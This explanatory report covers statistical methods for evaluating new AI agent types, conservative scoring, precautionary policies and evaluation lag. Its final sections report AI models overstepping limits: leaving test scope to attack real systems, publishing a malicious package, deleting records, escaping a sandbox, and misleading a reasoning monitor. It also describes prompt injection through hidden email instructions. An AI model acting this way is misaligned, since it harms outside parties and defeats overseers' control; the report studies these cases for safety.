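Once the tester has a few results from the new type, there is a middle course between relying on them alone and relying on the other types. A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each type its own success rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, whose centre and spread it estimates from all the data. The estimate for a type with few results moves towards the centre, which statisticians call borrowing strength. In a simplified version,

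estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × average of other types

w = (spread between types)² / [(spread between types)² + (standard error of own score)²]

Suppose the sixth type passes 3 of 12 independent tasks, a score of 25% with a standard error of 12.5 points. With the earlier spread of 9.3 points, w is about 0.36 and the estimate is 50%, with an interval of roughly 35% to 65%. If the type had the same 25% score on 100 tasks, w would be 0.82 and the estimate would be 32%.

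If the new type resembles the others, 50% is the better guess, because a score of 3 out of 12 probably includes some bad luck. If it doesn't, and its true rate is 25%, the model's estimate is twice the true rate and its interval excludes that rate. The exact interval from the 12 tasks alone, about 5% to 57%, is wider but includes it. Borrowing from other types has the most influence when data are scarce, which is also when testers are least able to check whether it is justified. In a safety test the error could be dangerous, because the model would pull an estimate based on a few alarming results towards the reassuring average of older agents.

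Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES partly for small samples, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Their agent example used 11,650 attempts at GAIA by four models, with about ten attempts per task. They let each task have its own success rate to handle the all-or-nothing pattern. A 2026 study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared models of this kind with simpler methods. When the amount of agent data changed, the hierarchical estimate of the effect of extra reasoning moved only a quarter as much as the estimate from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups of results. That stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because an estimate that depends heavily on its starting assumptions will also be stable.

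Hardy and colleagues have better evidence that borrowing can work. They ranked models using a hierarchical model fitted to all nine benchmarks together, then compared the ranking with results on four benchmarks they had left out. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement was 0.79, against 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

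Those nine benchmarks had models and scaffolds in common. Hardy and colleagues point out that a hierarchical model will still produce an estimate when parts of the data have no such connection, but its assumptions can't replace the missing evidence. A personal agent with its own model, scaffold and tasks has no connection to results for coding agents, and more sophisticated software for combining the results can't create one.

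The starting assumptions, or priors, can also be stronger than they look. In one HiBayES example, on coding and reasoning questions, the prior for the spread between subjects implies that if success rates are centred near 50%, most will lie within 10 points of that centre. The actual rates were 47% and 84%. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the prior, but a dozen results from a new agent might not be. NIST likewise finds that related models give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

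A sensible check is to leave out each known type in turn and see whether the others predict its score. In the example of five types, the other four give a range of 37 to 85 for the type that scored 77 and 41 to 93 for the one that scored 52, so both scores fall within their ranges. This shows that the known types are similar enough to predict one another, but the next type may still differ, so the tester should also publish an estimate that doesn't borrow from the known types.

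### How chess ratings treat a newcomer

Chess organisers face a similar problem when an unknown player enters a tournament. In the 1990s the statistician Mark Glickman designed the Glicko system, which gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, the standard error of that rating. A newcomer typically starts at 1500 with a deviation of 350, so the 95% interval runs from about 814 to 2186, and organisers can infer almost nothing from it about the newcomer's strength.

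Each game then adds information:

1/(new deviation)² = 1/(old deviation)² + information from the games

One game against a well-established player with the same rating reduces the deviation from 350 to about 248, and ten such games reduce it to about 106. Beating an opponent rated 800 points lower reduces it only to 343, because the win was expected. Similarly, a new agent's success on very easy tasks should hardly narrow its interval. The deviation grows again if a player stops competing, and testers could likewise widen an agent's interval after a major update.

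The system works because every game it rates is chess. An agent could have a small deviation after hundreds of coding contests, but those contests are weak evidence of how it handles email, so a tester should start again with a large deviation when the type changes. It is hard to say how large it should be, because Glickman could draw on long experience of how much chess players vary, but there is no comparable record for types of agent.

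### Why conformal prediction loses its guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, seems to avoid the need for such experience. It uses ranks, so it doesn't have to assume a bell curve, and its guarantee holds for small samples. If six scores arrive in random order, the sixth is equally likely to have any of the six ranks, so it has a 4 in 6 chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first five. For the five known types, the range from 52 to 77 is therefore a 67% prediction interval.

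A 95% interval of this kind would need 39 known types. In practice, testers usually forecast each past case, record the errors, and use them to set a margin around the next forecast. With 19 past errors, the next one has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so a margin as big as the largest past error gives 95% coverage.

This works only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. A new type of agent doesn't come last by chance. Suppose 19 earlier types all forgot each job and the twentieth doesn't. The error for the twentieth could be the largest almost every time, and the real coverage could fall far below 95%, perhaps to zero. The calculation would still return the same interval with no warning. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a known change by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, but this fails if none do.

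*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), notes that many methods for measuring uncertainty assume independent data, while each step an agent takes within a run depends on what it did before. A tester can avoid this problem by treating each complete run as one case, but the runs must then be exchangeable, so this doesn't help with a new type.

A method can fail abruptly outside the conditions it was set up for. In their simulator, Zhu and Chang calibrated a detector at one level of demand and tested it on fault-free data. It raised false alarms in none of the 15 trials at that level, but in 15 of 15 and 14 of 15 at the other two levels. The detector is not a conformal method, but it depends on a reference sample in the same way. Zhu and Chang treat such an alarm as a sign that the reference sample is out of date, which is a sound way to use it.

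### When the honest range is very wide

An estimate of "between 36% and 92%" for how well a new agent will work is too wide to be useful for some purposes, but it can still settle some questions. A narrower range from the same data would only hide the uncertainty. Luettgau and colleagues discuss a safety limit of 25% on a test of dangerous abilities. If the range of 36% to 92% came from such a test, all of it would be above the limit. If the limit were 60%, the range would not show whether the agent exceeded it, and what to do would depend on how harmful each possible mistake would be.

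The tester can also choose a form of report that suits the question:

| Report | Example | When it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A sixth type will score 36 to 92 | Somebody is comparing options or planning more tests | Readers may treat the middle as a measurement |
| One-sided bound | A sixth type will score at least 42 | Only one direction matters | Readers may forget the conditions |
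| No score | Not tested on messages from strangers | The test contains no relevant cases | Readers may take silence for a pass |

The bound of 42 is a little tighter than the bottom of the range because all of the 5% allowance for error is on one side. For safety, the one-sided bound is usually the best choice when relevant data exist, since the concern is that an agent causes harm, such as leaking passwords, too often. Kaur recommends publishing this bound instead of just stating that no harm occurred, and developers can calculate it from results they already have.

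Evaluators should give no score when even a wide range would require guessing about situations that never came up. Zhu and Chang planned to assess 72 combinations of component and demand level. They declined to score 17 for lack of data, later rejected another, and reported these refusals as results. Leaving them out without saying so would have made the test look complete. For very rare harms, Kaur similarly proposes that if no feasible number of clean runs could rule out the harm, the developer should admit this and name the other evidence it relies on.

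Even a small sample can produce a result worth reporting. If an agent leaks a password in 3 of 12 independent runs, the exact binomial method gives a 95% lower bound of about 7% on its failure rate in runs like these. That is a clear warning, although 12 runs are far too few to show that an agent is safe.

How readers respond to these reports is less certain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for AI evaluations, suggests that people may ignore uncertainty even when the calculations are good, but it includes no user study to test this. Plain wording probably helps. For the agent with 60 clean runs on 12 tasks, a tester could write: "We saw no leaks on 12 tasks. The failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 22%. We did not test messages from strangers."

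## When should missing evidence count against an agent?

If a test report ends with "We did not test messages from strangers", the owner of an inbox agent still has to decide whether the agent may answer strangers. The owner would be treating the missing test as a pass by letting the agent reply freely, or as a failure by blocking it. Conservative scoring means resolving such doubts cautiously, for example by assuming that an untested danger is present.

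### Which way caution points

If nobody has tested whether a new agent can break into computer networks, a government that worries about criminals should assume that it can. A company that wants the agent to find weaknesses in its own network should keep its human testers, on the assumption that the agent can't do this work. In general, it is cautious to assume that an untested agent is capable when the concern is danger, but not when the concern is quality. Evaluators should treat safeguards the same way as quality, so they should count an untested filter for fraudulent emails as no filter.

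The same test runs can therefore give two different cautious answers. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and 270 hours or more if it counts as success. A manager planning a project should use the lower figure. Someone assessing what criminals could do with the model should give more weight to the higher one, as a reason for concern if not as a measurement.

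Capability tests tend to underestimate what an agent can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its results as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". A buyer can plan around a lower bound, but relying on one to assess misuse is less cautious, because the agent may be more capable than the tests showed.

Evaluators can't be cautious about both danger and quality with a single combined score. If a rating site gives zero for every ability that nobody has tested, a new agent looks both useless and harmless. Evaluators should score danger and quality separately, and state how they treated missing evidence in each score.

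### Four ways to fill a gap

Suppose five known types of agent leak a password in 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.0% and 2.5% of runs, an average of 1%. Nobody has tested the sixth type. An evaluator has four main options:

| Treatment | Entry for the sixth type | What the evaluator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Leaks whenever it has the chance | The danger is present in full |
| Average of known types | Leaks in 1% of runs | The new type resembles the old ones |
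| Middle default | 2.5 out of 5 for safety | An unknown agent is a mediocre one |
| No score | Not tested | Nothing, so the reader has to decide |

Assuming the worst when evidence is missing gives the most protection, but the evaluator should assume only the worst that the agent's permissions allow. For example, an evaluator needn't assume that an agent might leak passwords if it has no access to them.

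Using the average is reasonable when the new type closely resembles the known ones, but it gives some developers a reason to withhold their test results. If a rating site assumes a 1% leak rate for every agent without published results, a developer whose tests show 0.2% will publish, and one whose tests show 2.5% will not. The agents without published results will then be worse than average as a group, so the assumed rate will be too low for them.

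Agent-Risk's *We Recalculated 974K Agents* describes a rating site that used a middle default when scoring about 974,000 agents. The site's first scoring system gave 2.5 points to every part of a score that had no data, which was 98% of the parts. As a result, 84.6% of the agents, or about 824,000, scored between 2.0 and 2.9. For example, if a score has five equal parts and four are set at 2.5, an agent with a perfect 5 on the remaining part gets 3.0 overall, and an agent with a 1 gets 2.2. The two agents would look fairly similar to a reader, even though the only real evidence about them is very different.

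The site then rebuilt the system to leave out the missing parts and spread their weight across the parts with data. The share of agents in the same band fell to 65.6%. Leaving a part out has the same effect on the score as filling the gap with the agent's average on the other parts. An agent that scores 4.5 on its description and platform but has no security data gets 4.5 overall, as if it had also scored 4.5 on security. A developer with a lower security result would therefore get a higher overall score by withholding it.

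The wider spread of scores isn't evidence of greater accuracy either. The only signals that separated agents in the site's data were the length of an agent's description, the sites that listed it and the platform it came from, none of which tests what the agent does. Agent-Risk also reports that its "verified" label, which is meant to show how much real data lies behind a score, did not distinguish between agents because almost any agent with a description and a source link qualified.

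For agents with no usable data, the site now displays a notice that data collection is in progress. This is more honest than a default score of 2.5, but it doesn't help a user who has to act before the data arrive. A sensible practice is to publish "not tested" as the finding and state separately what a user should assume in the meantime. That assumption can be the worst case if the possible harm is severe, or the average of known types if the harm is mild and the new type is close to an old one. The midpoint default has no advantage in either case, because the middle of a scale is not an estimate.

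### A decision after sixty clean runs

Often the evidence is thin but not absent. Suppose an inbox agent has completed 60 independent runs without leaking a password, and its owner can add an approval step that catches every leak. Approval costs the owner 1 unit of time and trouble per run, and a leak costs 50. If the agent leaks in a share p of its runs, then

average loss per run without approval = 50 × p

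Approval pays when this is more than 1, so the break-even leak rate is 1/50, or 2%.

The 95% upper bound after 60 clean runs is 4.9%, as the exact binomial method gives. That is above 2%, so an owner who acts on the bound should keep the approval step. Another owner might act on the expected leak rate. This requires a prior, a statement of how likely each leak rate seemed before the test. A uniform prior makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and after n clean runs it gives

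expected rate = 1/(n + 2)

Statisticians know this formula as Laplace's rule of succession. For 60 clean runs it gives 1/62, or 1.6%, and an average loss of 0.8 per run. That is less than the cost of approval, so this owner should drop it. The two rules disagree over a wide range of test sizes:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Expected rate | Advice from the bound | Advice from the expected rate |
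|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 4.5% | Approve each run | Approve each run |
| 49 | 5.9% | 1.96% | Approve each run | No approval |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1.6% | Approve each run | No approval |
| 149 | 1.99% | 0.7% | No approval | No approval |

If the figures of 1 and 50 include everything that matters and the prior is right, the expected rate is a better guide than the upper bound because acting on it gives the lowest average loss. Acting on the upper bound adds caution that the 50 should already reflect.

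The problem with the prior is that it assumes, as the binomial formula does, that the test runs resemble the agent's real work. Its starting expected leak rate of 50% may look pessimistic, but it doesn't account for weaknesses the test couldn't reveal. Suppose the test may have missed a weakness, such as obedience to instructions hidden in strangers' emails, that would cause leaks in 20% of real runs. A chance of just over 2% that it did is enough to raise the expected leak rate from 1.6% to the break-even point. Few people could honestly put the chance of a missed weakness in a new type of agent that low. So the owner should keep the approval step after all, and the calculation of expected loss supports this once it includes the doubt about the test.

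More clean runs help, though less than the table suggests. After 149 of them, the chance of a missed weakness would still have to be about 7% or lower to justify approval. Reaching 149 is also uncertain, since even on the uniform prior, the chance that the next 89 runs are all clean is 61/150, or about 41%. A tester who wants the bound to fall below 2% even with one leak should plan for 236 runs from the start.

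The break-even point also depends on how well the precaution works:

break-even rate = cost of precaution / (cost of harm × share of harms prevented)

An owner who clicks "approve" without reading might stop only a quarter of the leaks. The break-even rate is then 8%, above the upper bound of 4.9%, so even a cautious owner should drop the approval step or find one that works better.

For severe harms, the choice of rule does not matter. If a failure causes a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, a fully effective precaution is worthwhile whenever the leak rate is above 0.02%. The expected rate and the upper bound are both far above 0.02%, so both rules favor the precaution, and it would take about 15,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound below that threshold. For biological weapons, developers of the most capable models face a gap at least this large between the harm of a failure and the burden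 of a precaution, and they have several times adopted precautions before they had proof of danger.

### What developers did without proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is designed so that missing evidence counts against a model. It requires stricter protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, and also if Anthropic has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with these stricter protections, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard.

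Anthropic could not make that determination for Opus 4. It had cleared the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it could rule out a need for protections stronger than ASL-3, but it could not say whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. There were some warning signs. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons in internal tests, according to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Obsolete's critical report on the release.

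The precaution had two parts. Classifiers (programs that screen text) blocked a narrow range of requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls made the model harder to steal. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing these measures before any model needed them. That made the decision easier, because the release did not have to wait for the protections to be built. The classifiers still have drawbacks for users, since they require some extra computing and can block legitimate questions.

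Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. The new product combined a visual browser, a command-line tool and access to a user's files. A system met the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could. It argued that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements can together cross it even when no single one looks important.

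The test results were mixed. The agent scored no higher than earlier models on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. It had the best score of any model tested on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but fell below the median expert. Staff of SecureBio, a biosecurity group, also gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature, selected because OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually failed them. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. This is a hint that searching mattered, but ten questions selected this way can't reliably measure how much.

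None of the biological tests that OpenAI lists compared novices attempting laboratory work with and without the agent, which would have tested the threshold directly. Experts instead judged that beginners would still need practical skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced users back by months. The tests that were run were also partly unsound for this type of agent. It could look up answers on the web, which could raise its scores. Midway through SecureBio's testing, the agent apparently changed and began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of a long chain of searches. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the low scores from this malfunction would have counted as reassuring evidence.

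Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, agreed. Its *Risky Business* recommends that other developers also classify agents before they have definitive evidence.

In a more ordinary example from the same system card, closer to the inbox agent, OpenAI's staff tried eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. If those were independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 31%. OpenAI also trained the agent to ask for confirmation before sending an email or completing a purchase, and switched off the product's memory at launch so that an attacker could not use a prompt injection to extract stored data. Removing an ability is often the simplest precaution, because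 nobody has to estimate how often it would go wrong.

Anthropic's most recent decision went further and relied on a forecast. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings two years' progress at the earlier rate. The policy also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" all of this. According to the filing, Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged, with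 some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

So the missing evidence was an observed doubling. The drawback of waiting for one is that a benchmark trend can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Outsiders could not settle the matter from past data either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private version of the report, just short of two, yet most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who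 works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that it had.

The public also lacks some evidence that Anthropic holds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Withholding the forecasts did not make Anthropic look better, because they had led it to the more cautious classification. But the public cannot check whether Anthropic should have changed the classification months earlier.

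The classification's effect is also less clear than it was for Opus 4, where it put specific protections in place on the day of release. According to the November filing, Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications". Its policy does include plans for this situation, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could catch up. A precautionary label protects people only through the measures that follow from it, so a developer should name those measures when it applies the label.

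### What the EU code requires

All three decisions followed policies that the companies wrote for themselves. The European Union has a common text, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a short policy analysis, describes the Code as the default way to show compliance with duties under the EU's AI Act that have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act as adopted let the European Commission start enforcing those duties a year later. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show by some other means that it has.

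The rules on safety margins are in the Code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. The chapter deals with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models. The risks it names are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A personal agent that leaks one password falls outside all of these.

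The chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has each developer decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, usually by defining tiers of capability. When the developer compares a model with those tiers, it must add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- the risk itself may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
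- the assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to bring out what the model could do, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards may fail, for example because somebody gets around them.

Suppose a developer has decided to add extra safeguards to a model if it completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 50% in the only scaffold the testers tried. If better scaffolds raised earlier models' scores by 15 points, a reasonable margin would be 15 points. The model could then reach 65%, so the developer should add the safeguards. These numbers are invented, and the Code gives none. It requires a margin appropriate to the risk, and the developer must justify its size. This flexibility makes sense because the risks differ so much, but two developers with identical results could choose different margins and reach opposite decisions.

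The Code is more specific about when developers must evaluate a model again. A developer must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and run lighter tests at trigger points set in advance, for example by time, computing power, or the tools and users a model gains. It must update its report to the EU's AI Office when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. New tools, larger inference budgets, new ways of building the model into products, serious incidents and better test methods can all be reasons. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities have not changed.

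For new types of agent, the triggers matter more than the timetable. If the best time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows to about 3.2 times its length in six months, so a timetable alone would let the evidence become badly out of date. A trigger for new tools and new uses would apply on the day a chat model gains access to an inbox. The duty falls on the model's developer, which leaves a gap in coverage. A small company that builds a personal agent on another developer's model will usually have no such duty, and the model's developer may not know in detail what the company has built.

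### Objections to conservative scoring

Conservative scoring can penalize new agents for having less test data. Suppose an established agent has leaked a password in 5 of 1,000 independent runs, and a new one has completed 60 runs without a leak. The upper bounds on their leak rates are about 1% and 4.9%. If the break-even rate is 2%, the owner would add an approval step only to the new agent, even though it has not leaked a password. The new agent may well be safer, and its developer may not be able to afford hundreds of tests.

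This penalty is unfair to the developer, but the owner isn't making a mistake, because the owner has much better evidence about the established agent. The penalty should depend on the evidence about the agent and its type, not on the company's age or size. A large developer's first inbox agent should start with the same wide uncertainty as a small developer's, whatever the large developer's record with coding agents. A precaution can also help produce the missing evidence. An approval step records what the agent would have sent, so each job the owner checks counts as another run. After 89 more clean jobs, the owner could reasonably consider removing the step, if the jobs were varied and the owner actually read them. If no stranger tried to trick the agent during that time, the restriction on strangers' messages should stay.

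Worst-case scoring can also hide differences between agents. If every untested agent gets the lowest safety score, a buyer can't distinguish an agent that only drafts replies from one that makes payments, and a developer who has done 30 clean runs gains nothing over one who has done none. Evaluators should therefore base the decision on the worst case but report the evidence and the stakes as well. Thirty clean runs lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 9.5%, which is worth publishing even if it isn't yet low enough to remove a precaution. The stakes can differ even when the evidence is the same. If a failure by the drafting agent costs 5, because a person still has to press "send", the break-even rate is 20%, and 60 clean runs are more than enough to do without further approval. If a failure by the paying agent costs 500, the break-even rate is 0.2%, and 60 clean runs are far too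 few.

Labels with few levels have a similar problem. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI treated the reasoning version as High in biology, again without definitive evidence. From the label alone, a reader could not tell whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than ChatGPT agent, or whether the evidence about either had improved. If test scores are published next to the label, readers can work out at least part of this.

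GPT-5 also illustrates the worry that a precaution can become permanent. A developer can adopt one on suspicion, but removing it may require proof that the danger is absent, and no feasible number of clean test runs can prove that for rare catastrophes. Each new model then inherits the label from the last. This is sometimes correct, since the case for the label is stronger if ChatGPT agent was close to the threshold and its successor is more capable. But if nobody reassesses the label, users keep facing blocked questions and extra approvals because of a danger that may not exist.

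In its decision on Opus 4, Anthropic promised to keep testing and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Users therefore know which conclusion could lift the precaution, but not which tests would support it or when the company would decide. A more useful statement for the inbox agent would be: "The owner must approve replies to strangers until the agent completes 149 independent runs on hostile messages without a leak. We will review this rule on 1 June in any case."

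A precaution with an expiry date needs a rule for what happens if the evidence still hasn't arrived by then. If the precaution lapses, a developer that expects bad results can avoid testing and wait. That may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, where the precaution is nearly as bad as the harm. For severe harms, there should be a review on that date and a published reason for any extension, and the precaution should stay in place in the meantime. Evidence in an agent's favour should also have an expiry date, because 149 clean runs from before a major update are weak evidence about the updated agent.

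## What has evaluation lag cost?

Evaluation lag leads to harms from dangers that nobody tested for, and to burdens such as an approval step that takes up the owner's time on every run, even if it never stops a leak. Lag is responsible for these only if a method suited to the agent, available at the time, would have changed a decision or prevented the harm. It is easy to blame lag for too much, because after any accident somebody can describe a test that would have caught the problem.

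Suppose an inbox agent leaks a password because it obeyed an instruction hidden in an email. Evaluation lag is to blame if nobody had worked out how to test an agent that reads email from strangers, and a bad test result would have led the developer to delay the launch. If the developer had a sound test for hidden instructions and skipped it, the cause was carelessness. If the developer would have launched the agent regardless of the result, a better test would not have prevented the leak.

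Often nobody can tell what harm evaluation lag has caused. Journalists and security companies were already warning people about OpenClaw in February 2026, and a benchmark score might not have stopped anyone from installing it. The developers of the 25 agents in the AI Agent Index with no published safety results may have run good tests and kept the results private, which would be a failure of disclosure rather than evaluation lag.

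### Claude models in real computer systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The testers told each model that it had no internet access, but the test environments, all built by the same outside partner, were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

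- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in order to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. It did so in four separate runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.
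- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The open connection was an ordinary configuration mistake rather than a result of evaluation lag, because testers have always been able to check whether a machine can reach the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

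The tests also relied on assumptions that no longer held. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, so the designers were relying on the target machine to mark the boundary. They also ran the models without the usual cyber safeguards, which is standard when testing what a model can do. Both choices are fairly harmless with an agent that can't get beyond its target. But these runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, long enough for the agents to do a great deal on the open internet.

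A test can affect outsiders even when nothing is misconfigured. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did in its cyber tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard.

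Evaluation lag is probably to blame here. AISI had assumed that an agent with an open connection would stay within the scope of its exercise. If the model leaves that scope in 21% of runs, 13 trial runs on a convincing imitation of the internet would have had about a 95% chance of revealing the problem. AISI changed its practice when it learned of the problem, so it would probably have done so earlier if warned. However, the model might not have behaved the same way in an imitation.

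Anthropic's own testing had a similar gap. Before these incidents, it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. At 80%, two runs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the behaviour, so the hard part was thinking of the scenario. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

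A clear statement of scope may not be enough to replace a new test. Anthropic added a reminder of the scope to the Mythos 5 transcript and reran the model from that point. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a sentence in the opening prompt could have lost its effect long before the harm. But Anthropic added its reminders after the model had started on a harmful course, and an instruction given at the beginning might work better.

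### How the first explanation changed

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. The company also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

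By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were also misaligned. It found that they pursued the task recklessly and that their reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. To test for this bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

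Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the attack. With stronger signs that the target was real, the model noted this possibility in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. The model still went outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. It abandoned its original route only after an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet. The misconfiguration that let the models reach real systems therefore does not fully explain what they did there.

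The July explanation was wrong mainly because Anthropic put it together quickly. The company says its analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. More time with the transcripts corrected much of the error, so the error is weak evidence that a method was missing.

The delay in finding the incidents is a better reason to blame lag. The Opus 4.6 run took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. It was probably the earliest, since the other models are newer. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. If Anthropic had noticed the January run at the time, it could have checked the partner's environments before testing the later models in them.

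Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch behaviour like this. If they had been running in January, they would probably have prevented some of the harm. But a different kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated talk of a simulation misled it.

Even a correctly isolated environment can fail. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of one. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that an agent being tested hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which surprised officials. In August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It is unknown whether a test of the agent's ability to escape would have come in time to prevent the incident.

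### Assurances with too little evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey about the use of the model, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

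On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted it because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. A larger survey with better questions would have required no new method and made the assurance more credible, but there is little reason to think it would have changed the release.

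The August risk report had to support a harder claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed parts, but made no redactions.

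The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

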